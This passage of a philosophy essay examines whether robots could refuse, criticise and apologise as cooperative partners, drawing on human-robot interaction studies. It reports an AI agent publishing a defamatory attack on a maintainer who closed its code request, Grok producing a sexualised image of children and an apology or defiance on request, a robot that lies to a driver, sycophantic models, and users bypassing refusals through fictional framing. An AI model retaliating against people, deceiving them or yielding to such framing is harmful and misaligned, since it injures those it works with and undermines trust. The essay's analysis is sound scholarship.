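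They also think a robot needs explicit representations of its principles so that it can cite them when it justifies its actions. A system that only learned to act appropriately by watching people would have no principle to cite. This seems too strict as a condition on refusing, since people often recognise that something is wrong before they can say which principle it breaks. But the worry behind it is reasonable, because a machine may produce a fluent justification that played no part in its refusal, and then arguing against the justification will not change what the machine does.

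### What people do when a robot objects

Briggs and Scheutz also tested whether people take notice when a robot objects. Participants told a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to knock down towers of coloured drink cans. The robot was just finishing the red tower when they first met it. It knocked down the other towers on request but protested when told to knock down the red one. If the participant insisted, it kept protesting and eventually showed signs of distress. After three repeated requests, it knocked the tower down.

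Nearly all the participants who hadn't left the red tower until last responded to the protest by sending the robot to a different tower. Those who came back to the red one usually tried the command again, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had run out of protests. The researchers found this effect repeatedly, whether or not the protesting robot was the one that had built the tower. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) compared a small humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one. In their initial results, the robot's appearance made no significant difference to what people did or to how much agency they thought it had. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz considered whether people were responding to the sound of a voice rather than to the objection, and concluded that a protest in words can be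 useful without being spoken.

These robots could protest but couldn't hold out, and an experimenter was controlling them from behind the scenes. Their protests still changed what people did, which is a problem for Löhr's claim that the vocabulary would have no function with a robot that can't refuse. Löhr could reply that the participants didn't know they would get their way if they persisted. They may have changed their behaviour because they thought the robot could keep saying no. It is also hard to tell whether they were responding to a reason. People who stop when a robot seems upset might be kind, uneasy or tired of asking.

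The wording of a refusal matters too. Jackson and colleagues recruited 60 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks and kept 58 after an attention check. The participants watched videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaches two students to play Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asks a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or rebukes the student, saying that the request is wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations, in varying order, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

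Participants thought the robot's response was about as harsh as it should be only when it matched the seriousness of the request. They found a rebuke for wanting a hint much too harsh, and the evidence for this was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of almost 89,000. (A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are on one hypothesis than on another.) The evidence that the polite question was too mild for the student who wanted to look in the wallet was weak, with a Bayes factor of about 2.7. The robot became clearly less likeable in only one of the four combinations of request and response, when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers who are unsure should choose the gentler wording.

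People expect a robot's refusal to be in proportion to what it is refusing, much as they would expect of a person. But the participants were watching videos of someone else's embarrassment and rating the robot's manners. Someone could think the robot was too harsh with the student, just as they might think a satnav is too loud, without thinking she owed the robot anything.

### John and the sandwich

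Löhr's best example of a refusal that works involves a household robot, again called Anita, and John, a member of the family. John pushes her in a way that might damage her. She tells him not to do that if he wants her to keep making him sandwiches. He keeps pushing her, so she stores the event with his face and avoids him. When he next asks for a sandwich, she declines and gets on with something else. If he apologises and promises to behave better, she restores his status and makes the sandwich. If he eats it and then pushes her again, it will take much more than an apology to restore his status.

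Löhr says that John was not entitled to push her and that she was entitled not to be pushed. But he also denies that such robots have a right not to be harmed, so presumably he means that she has this claim only against the people she works with, and only while they work together.

We can use invented numbers to see what the refusal achieves. Suppose pushing Anita is worth 1 to John, tomorrow's sandwich is worth 2, and he values something tomorrow at 0.9 of what it would be worth today. If she is certain to refuse him the sandwich if he pushes her, he loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by doing so. This is more than the push is worth to him, so he is better off leaving her alone.

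Now suppose that the owner sometimes overrides Anita and makes her serve John anyway. If this happens with probability *p*, John's expected loss is 1.8(1 − *p*). The threat of refusal deters him only as long as

1.8(1 − *p*) > 1,

which means that *p* must stay below about 0.44. An owner who gives in to John about half the time has therefore taken away Anita's influence over him, although she still refuses him every time. She could make up for this by refusing for longer. If she withheld three days' sandwiches, the loss would be 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 4.9, and the threat would deter John as long as the owner overrode her less than about 79% of the time.

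Apologies can also undermine the refusal. If John loses nothing by saying sorry and gets his sandwich at once, he loses nothing by pushing Anita, however firm she and her owner are. The prospect of apologising will deter him only if he would lose more than 1 by doing it. Anita therefore has a good reason to accept his first apology readily but require something more with the second, so that he can push her once with little loss but can't do so every day.

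The numbers would be the same if John had kicked a fridge that locks itself for a day whenever somebody kicks it. The fridge would deter him just as well, but we wouldn't say that he owed it an apology. So if he owes Anita one, it can't be simply because her refusal leaves him worse off for pushing her. Unlike the fridge, she told him in advance what he was doing wrong, and she takes into account whether he has changed his ways.

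The owner can also override Anita in two ways. He can order her to make the sandwich, as a café manager might order a waiter to serve a customer who has been rude to the waiter. The waiter may do it, but he still objects and may resign. The owner can instead edit Anita's memory to remove the change in John's status, which a manager can't do to a waiter. Anita then no longer objects, even though nobody has answered her complaint.

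### Chat models that end the conversation

Löhr also imagines the robot Anita answering a customer service line. Arnold is blocking the line because he keeps talking about politics, which she isn't authorised to discuss. She criticises him for it, and hangs up if he doesn't stop. Similarly, chat models now routinely decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and usually give a reason. A user can sometimes change the answer by explaining why she needs the information. But users have also got round refusals by presenting the same request as a scene in a novel. This gives the model no better reason to comply, so a model that complies in both cases is only partly open to argument.

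In August 2025 Anthropic announced that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could end a conversation in its consumer chat apps. It intended the feature for rare and extreme cases in which a user keeps being abusive or asking for something harmful. The model was supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it had failed, or if the user asked it to. It was not supposed to do so when somebody might be about to hurt themselves or others. Anthropic described the feature mainly as part of its exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI models. Löhr would give a different reason, that refusing helps partners to coordinate.

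A refusal of this kind is easy to override. The user can't add messages to the conversation that the model has ended, but he can immediately start a new one, or edit one of his earlier messages and continue from there. Anthropic decides whether a model has the ability at all and when it may use it. It is as though John could get his sandwich by walking out of the kitchen and coming back in. The user may lose the thread of a conversation, but his status is the same as everyone else's. So the feature lets the model leave but gives the user little reason to treat it differently next time, which Löhr's argument also requires.

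### Whether saying no is a normative power

Löhr uses the phrase loosely when he calls the ability to say no a "normative power". In Hohfeld's sense, a power is the ability to change people's claims, duties or privileges. Joseph Raz narrowed the idea in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). On his account, if you move in next door to a family with a baby, you acquire a duty not to practise the drums at night, but you don't exercise a normative power. You do exercise one when you promise to babysit, and the promise binds you because it is good for people to be able to bind themselves in this way when they want to. For David Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), you exercise such a power when you change what somebody is obliged to do by communicating the intention to change it.

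Most refusals don't exercise such a power, because they leave people's duties unchanged. If a friend asks you to help move a piano and you say no, you had no duty to help before he asked and you have none now. Refusing consent also changes no duties, since the other person already had a duty not to go ahead. You do exercise a power when you take back a permission, for example by telling a guest to leave. You might also exercise one by pulling out of something you had agreed to do, if your saying so ends your duty to go on. But Gilbert thinks that a partner can't end a joint commitment alone. If she is right and Anita has jointly committed herself to building the house, then Anita breaks her duty to Arnold by walking off the site, however clearly she refuses.

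So to refuse further cooperation legitimately, Anita needs the ability to stop and a privilege to stop, but she doesn't usually need a normative power in the strict sense. She seems to need one to accept an apology, if accepting it releases John from something he owes her. She could also be exercising one when she changes John's status. For example, a household might have a rule that anyone who pushes the robot loses his claim to be served until the robot readmits him. By readmitting John, Anita would then change what he may demand of the household. But the power might be the household's rather than hers, and an exchange between two legal scholars bears on this.

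In *I, Robot have rights! Haven't I?*, Sampaio concludes that only something that can act intentionally can have legal positions that involve action, such as duties, powers and liberties (called privileges earlier). Claims and immunities concern what others must do or cannot change, so the law could give them to a robot that can't act intentionally. If the same goes for joint activities, Löhr has this backwards. A robot without intentions might have a claim not to be pushed, but it would have neither the liberty to stop work nor the power to let John off. Lacking a duty to continue, as a stone does, wouldn't be enough to give the robot the liberty to stop.

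Carpentier (2024), in *Which rights?*, replies that the distinction between active and passive rights makes no difference here. A right to education is a claim on other people, but only someone who can learn can enjoy it. So if rights require agency, claims do too. He adds that someone can have a duty to do something for another person who has no claim to it. For example, Carpentier thinks he has a moral duty to visit his grandmother, but he doesn't think she has a claim-right to his visits. Similarly, John may have a duty not to push the robot, perhaps because it belongs to his parents, without owing that duty to the robot.

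Carpentier proposes separating having a right from *actioning* it, for example by exercising, waiving or enforcing it. Anything can have a legal right if a legal norm gives it one. New Zealand law gives rights to the Whanganui River, and companies have the power to make contracts, but both depend on people to action these rights. When a chief executive signs a contract, she uses her own power to exercise the company's power to make it. Responsiveness to reasons matters only for actioning rights. Carpentier doesn't claim that AI systems will ever be responsive to reasons, but he thinks they are more likely to be than rivers, and that the law could treat them as agents whether or not they are.

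This makes it very easy to have a right, and Carpentier accepts that a norm could give one to a coffee cup. It also requires a norm. A legislature can make one, and perhaps a family can too, but Löhr's entitlements are supposed to arise from working together even if nobody has laid down any rules about robots. Carpentier's distinction does give Löhr a clear role for the ability to refuse. A robot that can be argued with could action a right itself, whereas a river needs a trustee. But showing that a robot could action a right doesn't show that it has one.

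### Extortion and forced compliance

Being able to set and enforce conditions isn't enough to give someone a claim that others meet them. Suppose a gangster threatens to break a shopkeeper's windows unless he pays him every month. The shopkeeper can even negotiate to some extent, because the gangster may accept less after a bad month. If the shopkeeper pays late and apologizes, he signals that he is ready to meet the gangster's conditions, which is what Löhr says apologies do. But the shopkeeper doesn't owe the gangster the money or an apology.

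Withholding help can be extortion too, even though a cooperob that does so isn't threatening to do harm as the gangster is. A plumber who drains your heating system in January and then won't finish unless you pay double is extorting you, because he had agreed to finish the job for the original price. A care robot that stopped halfway through lifting a patient out of the bath, in protest at his rudeness, would be doing something similar. We have to know what the parties owe each other before we can tell a fair refusal from extortion, so we can't work out what they owe each other just by looking at who is able to refuse.

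Löhr's better reply is that the conditions have to be reasonable, as he thinks the robot's condition was on the hike. If robot Anita refused to build the house unless Arnold hummed all day, he would have a motive for humming, but he wouldn't wrong her by stopping. Requiring reasonable conditions also rules out the gangster, who has no good reason for his terms. But it means that whether Arnold wrongs Anita by ignoring her condition depends mostly on the reasons for it. Her refusal gets him to pay attention to the condition, but doesn't make it wrong to ignore.

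The ability to refuse doesn't seem to be necessary either. A domestic worker may be unable to refuse her employer's orders because he has taken her passport and threatens to report her to the police if she leaves. He doesn't need to give her reasons or apologise to keep her working, so on Löhr's account an apology would have no function. Yet he clearly owes her one. Löhr says that if Anita were a mere tool or a "robotic slave", Arnold would make no mistake by ordering her to speed up without giving a reason. That may be true of a robot, but it is false of a human slave.

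Löhr could say that the worker does have the power to refuse, and that her employer has wronged her partly by stopping her from using it. A robot built to obey has no such power for anyone to suppress. This is a fair answer in her case, but it doesn't cover people who have no power to refuse. A nurse who handles a patient roughly owes him an apology even if a stroke has left him unable to speak, move or refuse anything.

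Löhr would probably reply that the power to refuse is necessary only for entitlements that arise purely from cooperation. He could say that the patient's complaint doesn't come from a joint activity, because anybody who treated the patient like that would wrong him. This seems to be Löhr's best answer, and it makes the power to refuse matter most for a party that has no other basis for its claims. A cooperob that feels nothing may well be such a party.

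If a robot has its entitlements only because it can refuse, though, its owner can remove its entitlement not to be pushed by disabling its ability to refuse. Doing this to a person would make things worse. An employer who takes away a worker's means of objecting doesn't owe her any less. Löhr can accept this consequence for robots, since he already lets the owner switch the robot off, but it means that what we would owe a cooperob differs greatly from what we owe each other.

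## Criticism, reasons and apology in both directions

Löhr wants a cooperob to be able to refuse, but also to criticise its partner, answer its partner's criticism and ask for reasons. On the walk, for example, the robot Anita asks Arnold why she should speed up.

Many machines require confirmation before they obey. A car's navigation system may prompt the driver to confirm a faster route that uses more charge, and he can press "yes" without having a reason. Anita's question is different because only some answers satisfy it. "The depot shuts at five" does if it is true and they have to get there, while "Because I say so" does only if Arnold is in charge of the pace.

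An employer who wants Arnold and Anita to be quick but also to save energy gives them a standard that neither invented. Suppose speeding up would save ten minutes and use fifteen units of Anita's charge. Arnold's demand is then justified if a minute is worth more to their employer than one and a half units. If it is worth less, he ought to slow down. Unlike the driver pressing "yes", Arnold can therefore lose the argument.

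Arnold can ask for reasons too. In the human version of the walk, Anita criticises him for going too fast, and he may object that she could go faster. Löhr says she must then explain why she had a right to criticise him rather than merely ask him to slow down. She might say that she can't walk at his speed for long. A robot could give a similar reason, such as a motor that overheats.

Löhr also describes how the robot might reply if Arnold asked why she had oversalted the soup. She could justify it (she will add water later), excuse it (the measurement was wrong), or apologise and say that it won't happen again. Arnold can dispute any of these replies, for example by pointing out that she never checked the scales. He couldn't dispute a description of her algorithm in the same way. Löhr mentions Dolores, a robot in the television series *Westworld*, who explains in repair mode that her algorithm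 makes her ask a personal question after a certain time. If a guest asked why she was prying, this reply would be true but rude, because it gives the cause of her question without defending it.

### Taking criticism up, and merely being changed by it

At times Löhr describes a much more modest role for the robot, which might be programmed to carry on after encouragement and change course after criticism. He compares this to a sophisticated form of supervised learning, in which people correct a system's outputs until it gets them right. But a spam filter also changes when someone marks a message as junk, and nobody thinks it has accepted the criticism. The filter lacks what philosophers call uptake, which here means grasping criticism as criticism and answering it.

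Uptake doesn't always lead to change. If Arnold blames Anita for the salty soup and she replies that he put in the second spoonful himself, she has understood him and has no reason to cook differently. A robot that merely learned from negative feedback would use less salt next time, although it had done nothing wrong. So unfair criticism is a better test of uptake than fair criticism, because a robot that understood fair criticism would also use less salt. Löhr requires a cooperob to tell justified from unjustified criticism, which rules out the spam filter.

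Early chat models often sounded as if they accepted criticism, whether or not they had made a mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that models would often admit to mistakes they hadn't made when a user merely questioned a correct answer.

Gary Watson's *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987) explains why uptake should matter to blame. Watson developed Strawson's idea that resentment expresses a demand, and treated blame as a kind of moral address. Addressing a demand to someone makes sense only if they can understand it. This explains why we don't resent a small child the way we resent an adult. She may stop pulling the cat's tail when we shout, but she doesn't yet understand what we are asking of her or why.

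Watson raised a difficulty for this with the case of Robert Harris, a murderer who had apparently rejected everything other people might demand of him. If we may blame only those who are willing to listen, the worst people escape blame. The condition should instead be that the other party can understand the demand, whether or not they accept it. A robot that understood Arnold's complaint and rejected it for a bad reason could then still be open to blame.

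It is harder to say what understanding requires. Watson later argued that psychopaths are not accountable to others in this way because they can't recognise other people's interests as making claims on them, even if they know exactly which acts others object to. A cooperob that stored Arnold's conditions and predicted his complaints might be in the same position. Löhr's examples don't rule this out, because a robot could behave as they describe by predicting complaints well.

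Stephen Setman proposes a stricter test in *A willingness to be vulnerable* (2021). He argues that we should welcome robots into interpersonal relationships only if they have something that functions like our own capacity for social norms. He distinguishes this capacity from following preprogrammed rules because it involves an open-ended responsiveness to correction, including the praise and blame people give each other.

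If Löhr's household robot had only the rules for dealing with John's pushing, she would have no response to a complaint that nobody foresaw, such as that she tells his friends how many sandwiches he eats. A person would understand the complaint at once, and would probably also stop telling his friends similar things, such as how late he gets up.

A robot that accepted every correction would soon learn bad manners from rude people in the house, so openness isn't enough either. The robot has to be able to learn new norms and also keep those that someone is trying to talk it out of. There is no formula for doing both, but people manage it fairly well by asking whether the person correcting them is right.

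### Five elements of moral competence

Psychologists and engineers have tried to say in more detail what a robot would need. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz divided moral competence into five elements:

1. a system of norms,
2. a moral vocabulary,
3. moral cognition and affect, which includes noticing violations and judging who is to blame,
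4. moral decision making and action,
5. moral communication, which includes criticising others and explaining oneself.

They suggested that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they think it has the first element and at least one of the others. A robot may have only some of the elements. It might judge correctly that Arnold was late but have no way to tell him, or it might scold him for lateness but never consider punctuality in its own plans.

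Norms are harder to build into a robot than a list of rules. According to Malle and Scheutz, people's norms depend on context, change as people watch what others expect and punish, and form a hierarchy whose order shifts between situations. Blame also requires judging intention as well as spotting a violation. In their example, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75% of people judge that she did it intentionally. If we learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, we conclude that it was intentional. If we learn that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, we conclude that she didn't mean to steal it.

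The same distinction applies when robots explain themselves. Malle and Scheutz say that someone who broke a norm on purpose has to justify the act with reasons, while someone who broke it by accident has to excuse it with causes. After an accident, people also want to know what the person could and should have done to prevent it. In the soup example, "I'll add water later" defends a choice. "The measurement was wrong" explains an accident, but Arnold can still ask why she didn't taste the soup.

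Malle and Scheutz say that their framework lists what people expect of one another and doesn't determine what "true" moral competence is. In their view, blame would regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot could learn from it and take it into account in its next choice. This condition is necessary for blame to work on a robot, but it is fairly easy to meet. A spam filter comes close to meeting it, so uptake must require more.

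Elizabeth Cargile Williams, a philosopher at Indiana University, thought in 2023 that chat models fell well short of uptake. Their essay *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), begins with anger at a supermarket's self-checkout machine for implying that a customer might be a thief. Cargile Williams proposes that we often take a stance towards machines between Strawson's participant and objective attitudes, in which we appraise them and get somewhat involved but don't hold them responsible. Full participation would require both sides to be able to reason with each other and "mutually contest and shape" the norms that bind them. Cargile Williams thought ChatGPT couldn't yet do this, because it couldn't comprehend moral norms or express a reasoned intention to set expectations for itself or its users. They thought it could only play-act, because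 it lacked understanding, consistency and embodied experience.

Part of this is now out of date. By 2026 people were running language models as agents that worked for days, kept notes, opened accounts and published what they wrote. Some of these agents clearly expressed expectations of the people they dealt with and of themselves. People still dispute whether the agents understood these expectations. But the demand for consistency now seems more significant than it did in 2023, when few people expected a chat model to remember a promise until the next day.

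### Standing to criticise

A criticism can be true and well understood, and the critic may still not be entitled to make it. If a colleague who has never arrived on time tells you off for being late, you may well answer, "Who are you to talk?" You can say this without denying that you were late, because you are challenging his standing, the position that entitles someone to criticise or make a demand.

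Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) gives the best-known account of where such a position comes from. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain and that he could easily end it, which is a reason a passer-by could also give him. Or you could demand that he get off. Darwall thinks that your demand gives the man a further reason, which depends on your authority to make it and on his being accountable to you. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal.

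If Arnold is standing on Anita's charging cable, she can give him the first kind of reason, that the cable will break and a new one costs forty pounds. For her criticism to be what Löhr says it is, she must also be able to give him the second kind. Darwall's account helps her in one way, because he thinks the authority to hold others to account goes together with the ability to be held to account oneself. If Anita could really answer for the soup, she would be close to being able to demand something of Arnold. But for Darwall, an accountable person must be able to make the same demand of himself that others make of him, as we do when we feel guilty. A machine that only adjusts when Arnold complains doesn't meet this condition.

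Machines can have authority of a more limited sort. At a tennis tournament, an electronic system can make the final call on whether a ball was out because the organisers gave it that job. A player who screams at it may break the rules, but the system can't complain that he was rude to it. Similarly, a robot on a building site might have the job of telling workers to put their helmets on. They would then have to listen to it about helmets, but it would still be an open question whether they owed the robot itself anything.

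People can lose their standing to blame others through hypocrisy or meddling. R. Jay Wallace has suggested that hypocritical blame is objectionable because hypocrites treat their own interests as more important than other people's. A robot could avoid hypocrisy fairly easily by checking its own record against each standard before applying it to others. Anita, for example, shouldn't scold Arnold for a delay if she has spent half the morning recharging. But being incapable of hypocrisy isn't enough to give something standing. A smoke alarm has no standing to lose, even if its own faulty wiring starts a fire.

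Meddling is a bigger problem for robots than it first appears. On Löhr's account, Arnold's lateness is Anita's business because they are building a house together, but his weekend drinking is not. A human colleague would know this partly because he wouldn't see most of Arnold's weekend, whereas a household robot might see and remember all of it.

#### A Confucian case for robots that rebuke

In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) start from the Confucian view that a person's duties come from their roles in relationships such as friendship. A good friend who sees you going wrong has a duty to remonstrate with you, because he cares about what sort of person you are becoming. Zhu and colleagues think a robot teammate should do the same. They hope its rebukes will help people develop what the philosopher Mencius called the heart of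 shame, which can grow into righteousness.

Zhu and colleagues had a practical reason to worry about robots that don't object. In earlier experiments, people read about or watched a person telling a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers. The robot asked which one the person meant. Afterwards, participants were more inclined than before to think that destroying a computer was permissible. The robot's question implied that it would comply, though it hadn't expressed approval. Zhu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

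Confucian ethics also limits when a robot should criticize people. Zhu and colleagues say that a rebuke works best before the deed, when the robot notices a bad intention in a request, and is worth making only if it is likely to help the other person reflect. The robot owes more concern to its teammates than to strangers. A son's rebuke of his father may be neither effective nor encouraged, because of the difference in power between them. Similarly, Malle and Scheutz expect people to regard robots as low in status. People of low status are not always free to voice moral criticism, so a robot may have to hold back unless safety is at stake. In a police or rescue team, it might have to earn its teammates' trust before it could enforce norms.

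This is a good case for building robots that object, but it supports less of Löhr's view than it seems to. The rebuke is meant to benefit the person who receives it. Zhu and colleagues say that such relationships could help people towards Confucian goals even if robots can't reach those goals themselves. Löhr's Anita, however, criticises Arnold for leaving *her* on the mountain. A friend who tells you to stop drinking has a different sort of standing from one who tells you that you have let him down, and Zhu and colleagues argue only for the first.

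#### How people rate a robot's rebukes

*We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, is the most recent experiment on rebukes discussed here, and it bears on both the wording of a rebuke and the standing to give one. It repeated an earlier study of 31 engineering students, this time with 200 people online. Participants watched ten-second videos in which Sam and Riley build circuits with a robot. When Sam leaves the room, Riley asks the robot to do something dubious. The requests ranged from tampering with the codes that determine Sam's pay, which participants rated 6.5 out of 7 for wrongness, to a playful prank, rated 3.6. The robot answered in one of four styles, and each participant saw each style and each request once.

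| Style of the robot's reply | Likely to be effective (1–7) | Appropriate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Direct but formal and polite | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar, as if among friends | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants preferred the direct replies, and one complained that he couldn't tell whether a hint meant yes or no. A direct reply can still be courteous, so this preference is compatible with the finding of Jackson and colleagues that a robot shouldn't be harsher than the request deserves. But it suggests that people don't want a robot to rebuke them in the tone of an old friend, which poses a difficulty for the Confucian model. The effectiveness scores are only onlookers' guesses, because nobody measured whether Riley behaved better afterwards.

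Mott and colleagues also asked what else people would want to know about such a robot in real life. Many asked about its power. One asked whether it had authority over the two people, like a manager or supervisor, beyond paying them and keeping score. Sixteen worried that an organisation might give it power over human workers, and about twenty were concerned about what it recorded and who would see that information. These people were asking about standing, though they didn't use the word. Nobody seems to have answered these concerns by pointing out that the robot's criticism was correct.

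### The parts of an apology

An ordinary apology usually does more than signal readiness to cooperate, which is the part Löhr emphasises. The person acknowledges what he did and that it was wrong, regrets it, offers to repair the damage if he can, and commits to behaving differently. People often leave out some of these parts, and a hurried "sorry" may be enough for bumping someone's elbow. But an apology for something serious seems defective if any part is missing.

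Suppose Arnold apologises to the robot Anita for abandoning her on the hike. He can regret it, carry her back to her station, pay for any damage, and promise to tell her next time, and he can keep that promise. He can also truthfully admit that he left without a word. But he can truthfully say that he wronged her only if she had a claim on him. An apology can't create the wrong that it acknowledges, just as a man who apologises to a coat stand he has mistaken for a guest hasn't wronged the coat stand.

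When Anita apologises to Arnold for the soup, different parts of the apology are in doubt. Arnold is clearly the one she might have wronged, since he has to eat the soup. If she is capable of uptake, she can acknowledge what she did and which standard it broke. She can repair the damage by making more soup. Whether she can regret what she did depends on whether regret has to be a feeling.

Her promise that "it won't happen again" is worth something only if whatever produces those words also affects how much salt she uses. If one program produces her speech and another controls her cooking, and the first never passes anything to the second, her apologies will not improve the soup. An engineer could check this without knowing anything about her inner life. This is not quite the same as checking whether she is sincere, because a sincere person may also be unable to keep his word. A partner who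 relies on the promise needs to know both whether she means it and whether it affects her cooking.

In the human version of the cooking story, Löhr says that someone who oversalts the soup and apologises believably is entitled to have the apology accepted. Few people would agree, even when only humans are involved. We may think it petty of Arnold to sulk over the soup, but it's odd to say that he owes the cook forgiveness. Applied to robots, the claim would strangely imply that Arnold could wrong a machine by staying cross with it.

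*Lying About Lying* (2023), by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard, tested whether the effect of a robot's apology depends on its content. More than 300 people took part online. In a driving simulator, they imagined that they were taking a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant falsely warned them that there were police ahead and advised them to stay under 20 miles an hour. When participants asked about this on arrival, the robot gave one of several replies. Some replies admitted the deception, with or without an explanation or an expression of emotion, and another was just "I am sorry".

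None of the replies fully restored people's trust, but the bare "I am sorry", which didn't acknowledge the lie, did best, apparently because people could take it as an apology for a malfunction. If the purpose of an apology is to get cooperation going again, and a good apology is one that serves this purpose, then the robot did well to avoid mentioning that it had lied. Most people would say that it had apologised badly, even though the apology helped to restore trust.

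### Three apologies in 2026

#### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through a computer. The change was a minor speed improvement for an issue labelled as suitable for beginners, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the request (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

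Rathbun (2026) soon published a second post, *Two Hours of War*, which appealed to the norm that open source should be about the quality of the code, not who contributes it, and accused Shambaugh of protecting his ego. Its list of next steps included watching whether he "responds or doubles down", perhaps appealing to the other maintainers, and documenting further incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

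The agent contested a norm in public and set an expectation for the person it was dealing with, which ChatGPT supposedly couldn't do in 2023. But its criticism was poor, because its complaint about Shambaugh's ego didn't answer his reasons. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had written up this issue so that a beginner could learn from it. He had spent longer on the write-up than the change would have taken him. Even so, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side.

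The agent then apologised in a post called *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. In the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, it admits to having crossed a line. DeepakNess, a blogger who followed the affair, quotes its promise to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The promise names a specific thing the agent had failed to do, which is some evidence that it took in the criticism. The apology did less to repair the damage, since people who had read only the attack would go on thinking badly of Shambaugh.

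The promise would have been hard for the agent to keep. Its operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the episode a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he rotated between several AI models, so the model that wrote the apology may not have been the one that handled the next contribution. The promise could have been passed from one model to another as text. OpenClaw agents can edit a file, called a soul document, that describes their character. If the agent had written "read the project's policies first" in it, the next model would probably have complied.

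People also write down their promises to remember them, and a promise kept with the help of a diary still counts as kept. But other people can't normally make you forget a promise by deleting it from your diary, whereas the operator could edit the agent's file, change its model or switch it off. According to a later post by Shambaugh, also copied by Longterm Wiki, the operator didn't explain why he had kept the agent running for six days after the attack. So the agent could perhaps have kept its commitment for as long as its operator let it, and only he could have guaranteed that it would.

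The operator also said publicly that he had neither commissioned the attack nor read it before it appeared, The Decoder reports, and he added his own apology to Shambaugh. He is anonymous, and nobody can check his account. Shambaugh had argued earlier that it made little difference to the danger whether a person had prompted the attack, but it matters a good deal to the agent's apology. If the operator had dictated both the attack and that apology, the agent would not have apologised at all.

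#### Grok's two letters

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provided a clearer case at the turn of the year, after it generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. A user of the social network X then asked it for a heartfelt apology, and it wrote one expressing deep regret, admitting a failure of safeguards and stating that xAI was reviewing the matter. Some news outlets reported that Grok had apologised. But when somebody asked it for a defiant non-apology, it wrote one telling people who minded the image to log off.

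The first letter has nearly everything an apology should have, but Grok wrote it in response to a request for a letter, and wrote the opposite letter in response to a different request. A novelist can likewise write a penitent speech for one character and a brazen one for another, and neither shows whether the novelist is sorry. To establish uptake, one would have to show that the criticism itself changed Grok's behavior, for example by leading it to decline the next request for such an image. The first letter's only promise concerned xAI, and only xAI could have kept it, by changing the safeguards that had failed.

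#### Anthropic's apology to its models

The third apology was from people to machines. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have and which it also uses in training. Near the end, the company apologises to any of its models that it may already have harmed or wronged through its mistakes.

An apology that begins with "if" is usually a bad sign, as when a politician who knows that people were offended says he is sorry if anyone was. Anthropic has a better reason for making its apology to its models conditional, since it says it doesn't know whether they can be wronged. Its apology therefore depends on the point in dispute, as does Arnold's apology to Anita for leaving her on the mountain. Anthropic's apology also names no particular mistake, so it is hard to say what would count as repair.

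The commitments are more definite. Among other things, Anthropic says in the document that it will explain its reasoning to Claude, ask for its feedback, and try to develop ways for it to flag disagreement. Anthropic could keep or break these promises, and outsiders could sometimes tell which. The same is true of Arnold. People who apologize to a machine can usually do what they say they will, even if the apology is lacking in other ways.

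This case differs most from an apology between people in the model's reply. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it both makes the apology and shapes how Claude takes it. Claude's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has made amends, and a refusal would be hardly better evidence of a grievance. People also influence each other's willingness to forgive, but if a man could rewrite his wife's character until she forgave him, her forgiveness would not be worth having, because she could not have withheld it for reasons of her own.

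### Whether people's blame would teach a robot anything

Blame can only serve the coordinating role Löhr gives it if people blame robots for roughly the right things. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with 513 people in the United States. Each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season made many people ill, and in the others heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

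Whether Jarvis knew mattered most. Stuart and Kneer measured this with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent for about 4%. The kind of agent made no significant difference to how wrong people thought the action was. So people seem to apply the ordinary distinction between knowing and not knowing to robots as well as humans, which gives Löhr's view some support.

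The exception was that participants blamed the robot less than the human employee or the company when people fell ill. They also blamed the knowing robot less when it caused harm than when the rain prevented any, although this difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). With human agents, worse results tend to bring more blame. Stuart and Kneer call the reverse pattern for robots the inverse outcome effect, and point out that it could be dangerous because a robot that learned from people's blame might come to prefer situations in which it knowingly ran a higher risk of hurting someone.

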